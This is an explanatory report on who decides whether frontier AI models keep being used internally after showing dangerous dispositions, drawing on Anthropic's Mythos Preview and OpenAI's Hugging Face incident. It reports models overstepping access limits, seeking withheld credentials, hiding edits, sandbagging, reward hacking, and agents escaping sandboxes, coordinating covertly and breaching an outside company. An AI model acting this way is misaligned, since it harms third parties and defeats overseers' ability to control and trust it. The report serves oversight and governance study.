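# Who approves continued internal use of an AI model that has shown a dangerous disposition

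## Internal use, dangerous dispositions and the decision to be made

Companies that develop advanced AI models usually use a new model internally before releasing it. Their staff have it write software and run research experiments, sometimes for months, and some models may never be released. If such a model shows a tendency to act dangerously, the company can cancel the public release and still keep using the model internally, so someone must decide whether that use should continue. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reported that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. Laws and company policies have since begun to cover it, though regulation still focuses on models that outsiders can use.

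Internal use means running a model inside the company that built it, for work such as coding and AI research, without releasing it. External release means giving access to people outside the company, whether the public or selected customers. The usual term for internal use in the literature is "internal deployment", which Stix and colleagues define as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts a model as in development while it is being built and as in internal use once it is doing jobs for the company.

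Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, think the word "exclusively" makes the definition too narrow. They would also count a publicly available model as internally deployed if the company uses it to generate training data or check other models. This matters when a company discovers a problem after release, because it can withdraw the model from customers but keep using it on its own code. The model is then in internal use under the narrow definition too.

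### From training to release

Developers train an AI model, test it and then, in theory, decide whether to release it, but they start using it internally before that decision. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal testing, evaluation and iteration before a possible release. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking ability that was available internally for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has said its staff used the model widely during the later stages of its development.

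By the time a company considers releasing a model, the model may already have written much of the company's software, often with fewer restrictions and wider access than any customer would get. Some models never get a release review. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number to be used only internally, possibly for as long as they are in use, because a company that keeps its best model to itself also keeps the advantage it provides.

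### What models do inside the company

Most of the public detail about internal use comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing lists Claude's jobs at the company: taking part in experiments, generating and processing training data, carrying out automated evaluations and safety audits, and writing and reviewing code.

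Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives examples of everyday internal use. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to three days. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes to the company's code before they are merged.

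The research can be just as independent. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents (models that take actions on a computer over many steps) studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

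Models also help to build their successors. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Claude takes part in testing too, since Anthropic's list includes evaluations and safety audits. This is a problem if the model doing the testing has a dangerous tendency that nobody has noticed.

The amount of this work has grown quickly. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and in September it wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions. Average daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Montoro points out that the prospectus never defines a "contribution", which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure because they capture quantity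 over quality.

The research figure is lower and probably more informative. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from about 1% early in the year, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that no part of the measured work ran fully autonomously. It also reports that about 30,000 agents run on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

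Outsiders can check only some of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed Anthropic's staff and used internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

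Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction over the autumn. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. By early November, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the warning was based on internal estimates and expectations about future models, and that people still direct development.

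For these reasons, a company that takes its best model out of internal use slows its own research while competitors carry on. But the slowdown is easy to overstate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI model, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. A company that withdraws one model would ordinarily fall back on the previous one, so it would lose only the newer model's advantage over it.

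### Disposition and capability

A dangerous disposition, which researchers often call a "propensity", is a tendency, shown in behaviour, to act harmfully or without permission. It differs from a dangerous capability, which is only the ability to do harm. Suppose an engineer asks a model to repair a failing software test, and the password to a live customer database is in a nearby file. Any capable model could use that password, including one that leaves it alone and reports that it cannot repair the test. A model that logs in and copies the customer records it needs to make the test pass has also shown the disposition.

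A developer can limit the danger from a model's capabilities by controlling who uses the model and for what. These controls help much less when the danger comes from the model's own conduct. The engineer in the example was honest and asked for nothing improper, but the model went into the database anyway.

The most serious dangerous disposition described in the literature is what Stix and colleagues call scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those its developers intended. A disposition can be dangerous without scheming. For example, a model that openly breaks a rule to finish its task, and records this in its log, has still acted without permission. A company that waited for proof of scheming would not act on such cases.

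### When a model has shown a disposition

The clearest evidence of a dangerous disposition is an incident in real work, where the model acted on it with real permissions on a real system. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to KSL. Incidents can also be found by a monitor, which is software, often another AI model, that checks a model's actions or written reasoning and raises an alarm or stops the work. Anthropic has said publicly that it screens every action its agents take on its main platform before the action goes ahead, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, which is over 21,000 blocks. Many are presumably trivial, and no company could hold a meeting over each, but a run of similar blocks, such as repeated attempts to reach one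 forbidden server, may warrant one.

Repeated tests can measure how often a model misbehaves, which a single incident cannot. Testers usually work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems, where they can present the same temptation a hundred times with small changes. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in actual use. A test that finds no misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence than one that does, although the artificial setting may also have contributed to any misbehaviour found.

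Training records are the third source. Developers can keep logs of a model's attempts at tasks during training, and a later search may reveal a habit that nobody noticed at the time, such as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Later training may have removed the habit, or only made it rarer and harder to spot. A pattern in the records is therefore a good reason to test the finished model for the same behaviour, and to do so soon if the company is already using that model.

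A company should probably not need much proof before it treats the disposition as shown, because at this stage the finding only obliges somebody to make a decision, which can be to carry on as before. A single incident may have been caused by a badly worded instruction, and a fuller inquiry can establish that.

### The four possible outcomes

*Full use* means the model returns to all the work it did before the finding, under the ordinary controls that apply to every model in the company. This could be the right decision if the incident turned out to be an employee's mistake, or if the developer retrained the model and there is good evidence that the disposition is gone.

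*Restricted use* lets the model do some jobs and not others. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which internal uses they prohibit, and their examples would serve as a first list of things to withhold: putting code into production autonomously, accessing customer data unsupervised, accessing clusters of AI chips, and changing its own weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves). The company might also limit the model to named staff or have a person approve each consequential action. Restricted use can allow anything from one narrow task to nearly everything, so readers learn very little from a statement that a company has restricted a model unless it lists the prohibited uses.

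Under *study in isolation*, researchers run the model in a sandbox to find out why it acted as it did, and it does no other work. There is a good case for keeping this option open, because the model is the best available example of its own fault and a successor trained similarly may share it. This option can be hard to distinguish from restricted use, since a model under study that produces useful code may gradually be put back to work. A workable test is whether anyone outside the study relies on what the model produces.

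*Retirement* means the company stops running the model entirely. The decision can be reversed later unless the company deletes every copy of the weights. Either way, the model's past work remains, including any code in the company's systems and any training data that has gone into other models.

### Five roles in the decision

A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which risks it tests for, what safeguards those risks require and who decides, so it is the obvious place to look for who chooses among these outcomes. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Much of the public evidence comes from two other kinds of document, system cards and risk reports. A system card is published with a model and describes the developer's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the danger its models pose after safeguards, including some models used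 only internally. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report, arguing that the model is safe to deploy, whenever it begins internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model. A model that has just shown a dangerous disposition is riskier than the company had believed, so by the same reasoning the company should write a new report even if the model has not changed.

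Even a framework that names a responsible person can leave it unclear what that person is responsible for, because "oversight" covers several different jobs.

| Role | What its holder does |
|---|---|
| Pausing | Stops the model's use at once, before anyone has decided what happens next |
| Advising | Gives the approver evidence and a recommendation |
| Approving | Chooses the outcome and sets its conditions |
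| Overseeing | Watches the permitted use from day to day and enforces the conditions |
| Reviewing afterwards | Checks later whether the decision was sound and whether the company kept to it |

The approver is the person or body whose decision permits the use. An authorization is the record of that decision, stating what work the model may do and on what conditions. People in the other roles can have a great deal of influence but cannot give that permission. For instance, METR (2026) published an outside review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and expected the company to revise the public text accordingly. This after-the-fact review seems to have affected the argument, but it was an assessment of the company's reasoning and did not permit any use.

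Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures, which are tasks of oversight and review rather than approval. Stix and colleagues propose an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, which would "supervise internal deployment decisions" and enforce the rules on use. "Supervise" could mean making the decisions or checking that somebody else made them properly, and a company adopting the proposal would have to settle which.

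If it is unclear who approves the model's return to use, a safety team that gave advice may believe that the executives approved it, while the executives believe that the safety team cleared it. The engineers, who have heard no objection from either, may then start using the model again, and the pause lapses without anyone having decided to end it.

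## Reviewing a model before it is first used inside the company

A company deciding whether to let a model back into use will want to know what it originally permitted. A good record of that permission includes who gave it, the work it covered and the tests it was based on. The company needs this record to tell whether the new finding contradicts the result of one of those tests, and whether the model was doing permitted work when it misbehaved.

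In February 2026, Anthropic began making a separate decision about whether to allow a model's first internal use. Until then, it allowed internal use as soon as staff judged a version of the model ready, based on tests run during training. These early versions could go into coding tools, including an "auto mode" in which the model works without a person approving each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the review that the company added before that model's internal use.

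### The 24-hour review

During training, Mythos Preview looked likely to be far more capable than earlier models. Anthropic worried that a misaligned model, one whose aims or conduct depart from what its developers intended, might act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems. Anthropic therefore kept the first usable version out of agentic tools, such as its coding tool Claude Code, for 24 hours and let only a small group test it during that time.

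Staff from the teams for alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Several looked directly for misbehaviour. In an automated audit, another AI model led Mythos Preview through invented scenarios, and staff ran a second version of the audit while suppressing Mythos Preview's internal signs of recognising a test. They also replayed a week of employees' real prompts to coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tested whether it would steal model weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, on which other protections depend.

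Other assessments measured how well the model could evade safeguards. The team checked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. It also measured how much the model could work out in a single pass through its network, without writing its reasoning down, because a monitor that reads written reasoning cannot detect reasoning done this way.

The team recommended going ahead after finding no evidence of "coherent misaligned goals", meaning unwanted aims that the model pursues consistently across situations. Even under pressure, the model refused to help steal weights or keys. In one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation before Anthropic lifted the block, and the first early version went into internal use on 24 February. Anthropic published the system card in April.

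Some of the results were concerning. Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor flagging it. It also misrepresented its work, sometimes reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. These findings would have justified some conditions, such as requiring people to check the model's work before relying on it in safety research. Anthropic's account of the review mentions no conditions that leadership attached to the permission.

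### Why the review missed the worst behaviour

The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic calls the review a coarse check on the most acute risks and explains why it fell short. The company was most worried about long sessions in which the model works as an agent, but the AI auditor had difficulty faking very long sessions. Because only a small group could use the model, it was also given fewer kinds of work than it would be in general use, and the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to concentrate on blatant failures. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the real coding tools.

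The behaviour was also rare, which made it hard to find in testing. Anthropic's monitors later found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event, a tester needs about 30,000 independent samples if it occurs once in 10,000, and about three million if it occurs once in a million. The automated audit for the full system card consisted of 2,300 sessions. An audit can do better than these figures imply because it deliberately sets up temptations that seldom arise in ordinary work, but this only helps with temptations that someone has thought of.

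The training records contained some warning signs. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get round network restrictions and download material that would let it shortcut its task, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. These figures cover much of the training run, so the reviewers in February had probably seen only part of the evidence. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar reward hacking and was somewhat concerned, but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. The company admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first used these versions.

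Comparison with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also misleading. On tests that isolated the model's own choices, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than Opus 4.6. The extra danger came from what Mythos Preview could do and the work people gave it. Anthropic compares it to a skilled mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the guide for harder climbs. As staff came to trust Mythos Preview, they often gave it wider access than earlier models and checked on it less often. Approval based on a favourable comparison can therefore go out of date even if the model does not change.

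### What the model did in internal use

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them involving earlier versions of the model. The model generally went past a limit to finish a difficult task. Some versions searched for passwords and access keys that nobody had given them, and in several cases reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One version posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked another version to end a single evaluation, it shut down all the similar evaluations that other staff were running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

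In a few cases the model also hid what it had done. One version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the changes would not show up in the files' history. Another came across an answer by a prohibited method and reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. Anthropic's researchers found patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation in the model's internal activity during these episodes. They take this as evidence that the model was aware it was being deceptive.

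In another serious case, a simulated user in a test told an early version, which was already in internal use, to escape from a sandbox and send the researcher a message. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. It did not reach its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

Anthropic is fairly confident that Mythos Preview was recklessly pursuing the tasks people had set and had no hidden goal. A review that looked mainly for scheming could easily miss this kind of dangerous disposition. Use by the company's own staff was evidently a harder test than the small-scale trials with outside partners, which produced no reports of serious incidents, although some of the partners had early versions.

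### What Anthropic changed and who decided

Anthropic kept using the model internally and changed how it trained later versions. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model, the company added several training exercises that tempted the model to give itself extra permissions, destroy things while cleaning up or go beyond its task, and penalised it when it did. Some exercises began with the misbehaviour already under way, to train the model to admit the problem and avoid making it worse. They gave no reward for finishing the task, since that might have taught the model to misbehave more discreetly.

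The exercises were deliberately designed not to copy the settings in which the incidents had occurred, so any improvement in those settings is some evidence that the model had learned a general lesson. Anthropic also added filters after its monitors found the model occasionally putting confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open.

All the most severe incidents came from versions that predated the most effective training changes. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts in lower-stakes work, and Anthropic does not believe the tendency is completely gone. By April, staff were using the model widely for research, model training, security and safeguards, in some cases without frequent human involvement, though it had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic put the overall risk from the model's misaligned actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

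In its account of the incidents, Anthropic does not state when they happened, when each earlier version went out of use, or whether it suspended any of these versions, including the one that hid its edits, after an incident.

It is also hard to say who approved any of this. The nearest thing to an approver for the first use is "research leadership", which reviewed the recommendation, but Anthropic names no individual, and reviewing a recommendation is not quite the same as approving it. There is even less information about who approves continued use. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of how a new model affects the analysis in the latest risk report, but the officer could make that judgement about risk without anyone having asked whether use should continue.

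Anthropic describes a fairly informal process for individual incidents. Somebody reports the behaviour on the company's internal Slack, and staff weigh various factors to decide how much effort to put into investigating it. The company expects an investigation to lead, where appropriate, to steps such as reversing the damage, adding security patches or changing the training. It does not include suspending the model among its examples or identify anyone who would decide to do so.

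Anthropic's reasons for continuing are that it believes the risk was "ultimately manageable" and that it found the model very valuable in early internal use, though it adds that this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent. These may well have been good reasons, but Anthropic gave them in retrospect, in April, and a reader can't tell whether someone weighed them at the time or whether use continued because nobody stopped it.

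### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait longer before one kind of internal use. After training a model that is more capable than existing ones, Anthropic will wait 14 days, "as an experiment", before using it in research meant to make later models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent actions as first steps towards rules he would like to see in law, including speed limits on AI that improves AI.

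The 14-day wait is longer than the 24-hour Mythos Preview review but restricts much less. The 24-hour hold kept the model out of all agentic tools, whereas the new commitment rules out only capabilities research. A new model could apparently be used for safety research or ordinary product code on the first day. The quoted commitment also sets no tests for the 14 days, and the wait expires without anyone's approval. It is unclear who would have to extend it if staff found something alarming on day 13.

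When the 14-day period starts may matter even more. It begins "after training", but Mythos Preview was in internal use well before its training was complete, and the worst incidents came from those unfinished versions. If the period starts only when the final version is ready, the commitment needs a separate rule for earlier versions. Otherwise staff could use an unfinished model for capabilities research and then set the finished one aside for two weeks.

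The wait makes more sense as a way to slow research down. Amodei presents it that way, as a "control rod" for the automation of AI research (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

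Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, this would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland considers the delay "non-negligible" and the wait good practice for longer ones. Häggström finds the wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that the total gain would be 84 days, even if six more generations of models remained before Anthropic lost the ability to stop and all progress halted during each wait.

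These estimates are also relevant to how much reviewing a model before use would slow research. If researchers lose little by working with the previous model for two weeks, a company can't easily argue that it has no time for a proper review.

Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. He also proposes that companies complete a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin using a new frontier model internally. The assessment is probably more useful for deciding whether to permit that first use, because it would give the approver evidence to read, which a waiting period alone would not.

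### A fixed hold or a staged opening

The main alternative to a fixed hold is a staged opening, in which the company permits one kind of work at a time. It would start with work where mistakes are easy to undo, and someone would check the monitoring records before permitting the next kind. Neither approach would have caught every problem in the Mythos Preview case. The 24-hour hold missed the worst ones, so the comparison below is between the new 14-day wait and a staged opening.

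| What Mythos Preview did | With a 14-day wait before capabilities research | With a staged opening |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for withheld passwords and keys | Could still happen in other work, where monitors might record it before research began | Likely to show up early, in an environment that holds no valuable credentials |
| Posted internal material publicly | Could still happen in other work | Harder while the model has no internet access, though one version broke out of a restricted network in a test |
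| Shut down other people's evaluations | Delayed only if running evaluations counts as capabilities research | Avoidable while the model can control only its own user's jobs |
| Hid what it had done | Probably too rare to appear in two weeks | Probably too rare to appear in a small early stage |

The staged opening does better on the first three, and there is some evidence that its restrictions would help reveal the problem. Anthropic found that attempts to get around limits were most common when the model lacked the access it needed for a task, for example because its sandbox was too restrictive or it had no login for a service. An early stage with tight permissions would create those conditions and provoke more attempts, so the company would need to be confident that the restrictions would hold.

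A model's good behaviour at one stage is only limited evidence of how it will behave at the next. Anthropic reports an exercise in which researchers deliberately trained a model so that it put bugs into code only after using the same memory file across several sessions. The company's alignment audit missed the problem, although its monitoring caught the behaviour. Anthropic notes that a model like this would do no harm in its current internal work, but might start to if staff introduced a new tool that triggered the behaviour. A company should therefore treat a new tool as a new use and check the model again, even if staff have used the model for months.

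Stages also have drawbacks. Each one requires a decision, and under pressure to move quickly the later decisions may become formalities. Stages also depend on people reading the records, because if nobody reviews what happened in the first stage, it only delays the launch. Anthropic's main monitoring system works after the event, and researchers review about 50 sessions a week by hand. The system initially flagged two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but it never passed them on to a researcher.

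A short hold is still worthwhile for harms that a company cannot undo, especially the theft of model weights. Monitoring that detects such harms only afterward is little help, and a day of hostile testing by security specialists is at least a start. For most other work, it is better to open uses one by one after the hold. The 14-day wait could serve as one of these stages if Anthropic used the new model for other, closely monitored work in the meantime and had someone read the results before allowing it into capabilities research. With Mythos Preview, that would have provided up to two weeks of evidence from real work. Anthropic has not disclosed whether any of the serious incidents happened that early.

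Separate permissions also make it easier to respond when something goes wrong. If a model misbehaves on a shared computing cluster, the company can withdraw its access to the cluster and let it continue low-risk work while staff investigate. With a single general permission, the company would have to take the model away from everyone or draw up new limits in a hurry.

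## Stopping or restricting the model while the decision is pending

Choosing between full use, restricted use, study in isolation and retirement can take days or weeks, and a model left running can do more harm in the meantime. A company therefore needs rules for the first few hours, covering who may stop the model, how much of its work stops, and what keeps it stopped until someone decides. Pausing a model doesn't determine whether it will be used again, so a company can allow far more people to pause it than it would trust to approve its continued use.

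### Who can stop the model

The engineer working with the model is often the first to notice a problem. If any employee may stop the model, that engineer can act without first finding a manager. But a junior researcher may be reluctant to halt a colleague's expensive experiment, and may not have the technical means to do it. An on-call responder has the tools and is used to emergencies, but may see only the latest alert and not know what the model did last month.

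An automatic system can act much faster than a person and works through the night. OpenAI automatically stops training work if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Automatic stops only catch behaviour that somebody thought to look for, so people also need the power to stop work. A reasonable arrangement would let any employee or automatic system stop a single run, and let on-call responders stop a whole category of work or the model itself.

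### Why restarting should be harder

The company loses only some hours of work if responders stop a harmless run, because it can start the run again. Restarting a dangerous run may let the model leak data or break into another company's systems, which nobody can undo. Suppose that pausing an evaluation for a day costs $100,000 in delays and a break-in would cost $100 million. The pause is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the break-in. Responders can't reliably estimate such a small chance in the middle of the night, so it makes sense to decide in advance that they will stop the model whenever they are unsure.

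The company has had a chance to investigate by the time it considers a restart, so it can fairly ask for more evidence. The people pressing for the restart are often those whose project is waiting, which is a good reason for someone else to decide.

For the same reasons, a pause should have no expiry date. Automatic expiry, as in Anthropic's 14-day wait, may be acceptable for a new model that has shown no dangerous disposition, but a model that has shown one should stay paused until an approver acts.

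### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff had to decide several times whether to stop the same group of models. The company had been training a research model that only a few staff used and that it never intended to release. In July it was testing this model and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access, but the agents found ways to communicate, got out of the sandboxes, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the exercises.

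This happened in testing rather than everyday internal use, but staff faced the same choices about stopping and restarting. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and a shorter companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), record what staff decided at each point.

The first chance to stop the model came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board for other agents and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not report what the team did in response, and agents kept misusing the server through June.

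On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. On-call responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into the network. The responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. By then agents had held administrator access to the server for a day, and they kept using it until 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

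Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised account and programs on the server, and concluded that it had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt server online. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier.

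Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet, and on 8 July they set up a new message board. Over the following days they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and METR investigated the agents' behaviour together. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July.

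Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity on the same server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own cloud systems and took control of one of its machines. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and it publicly disclosed its involvement the next day.

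Shutting down the research model took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public notice to announce that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. On 29 July, staff shut down another saved version from the same family that they had only just identified.

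A company can't stop a model quickly if it doesn't know where every copy is running. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built, which tracks the models running across its research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Model output also stops if the system itself fails.

Locking the weights away was also a sensible holding measure, because it ended the model's use and still left all four outcomes open.

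### How much to stop

The July events are useful for judging how much a stop needs to cover, because the agents shared what they found and more than one model took part.

| What the company stops | Effect it would have had in July | What would have carried on |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Halts the agents in that run | Agents in other runs, with the same message board and stolen credentials |
| All cybersecurity evaluations | Prevents the Hugging Face intrusion, which came from these tests | The research model's training and its other uses |
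| The research model everywhere | Prevents most of the intrusion, which this model drove | GPT-5.6 Sol, and a different internal model that used leftover key material to regain administrator access on 19 July |
| Every model able to run code in the shared research environment | Prevents nearly all of it | Work elsewhere in the company, though much safety research would stop too |

Stopping a single run is enough when a model has misbehaved alone in a sealed environment. If agents share a server or can leave files for each other, responders should probably stop a wider set of runs at first, then narrow it as they learn more. An unaffected project can resume the same afternoon, whereas stopping runs one at a time gives the remaining agents time to continue.

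After 20 July, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then restored a limited way of running code and considered each remaining project separately.

### Why the repair was not enough

The repair in early July rebuilt the server and deleted the messages, but it left the research model unchanged. The model had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded the model for probing its surroundings and getting around obstacles, and that the model did this more often as one of the training runs went on. The model still had this habit after the repair and soon found another flaw.

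Before the restart, staff had to consider whether the server was safe to use again and whether these models should return to hacking exercises at all, given what they had just done. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions anyone putting the second question to an approver, and the leaders in charge lacked the information that would have prompted them to do so.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, argues that the growing problems in training were "not that hidden". This is a little harsh as applied to the training records, because OpenAI found the trend by rechecking them with improved monitors, knowing what to look for. The criticism is fairer for 27 June, when responders had the message board in front of them and needed no new tools.

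An approver might not have refused the restart. Most people would probably have agreed to it if they had seen only the repair report. An approver who also knew about the late-May sightings and the June alert might still have let the tests continue, but with someone watching the agents' messages or without the shared server. So a pause should also require someone to collect everything the company already knows about the model's conduct. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that such an investigation begin by establishing which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

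Repairing one hole in the containment is also weak grounds for restarting the model, because there may be others. OpenAI later had its strongest models attack its strengthened containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, lists what the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

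### The 30-minute rule

In August OpenAI introduced a rule for its most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so about an hour could pass between detection and the pause.

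The rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing but decided that it did not justify stopping the run. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false, but it was genuine. On 19 July they would have had until about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. Both comparisons assume that the alerts would have counted as severe, which is doubtful for the June alert because it concerned only a network scan.

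OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and learning what kind of behaviour its monitors had missed.

OpenAI "expects" a pause, but its published rule doesn't describe what happens if the three teams disagree. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

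Half an hour is also a long time for agents like these. On 19 July, they took control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud and, 49 minutes later, had created a new administrator account for themselves. OpenAI can now halt a model in 35 seconds, so most of the delay comes from people deciding whether to do it. For alerts this serious, it would probably be better to pause the run first and then give responders the 30 minutes to show that it can safely continue.

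### Who can approve the restart

OpenAI has published more about stopping a model than about restarting one. Its technical report lists "approving restoration" among the decision rights the company still has to clarify. In the companion post, OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Neither document names a person or body with that power.

OpenAI's earlier policies don't settle the matter either. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, outlines an incident response plan in which staff assess, investigate and contain a problem, but it doesn't specify who can order or end a pause. The closest published rule is in the *Preparedness Framework*. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That process is designed for major decisions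 about deploying advanced models, and it is unclear whether it would apply to restarting an evaluation two days after an outage.

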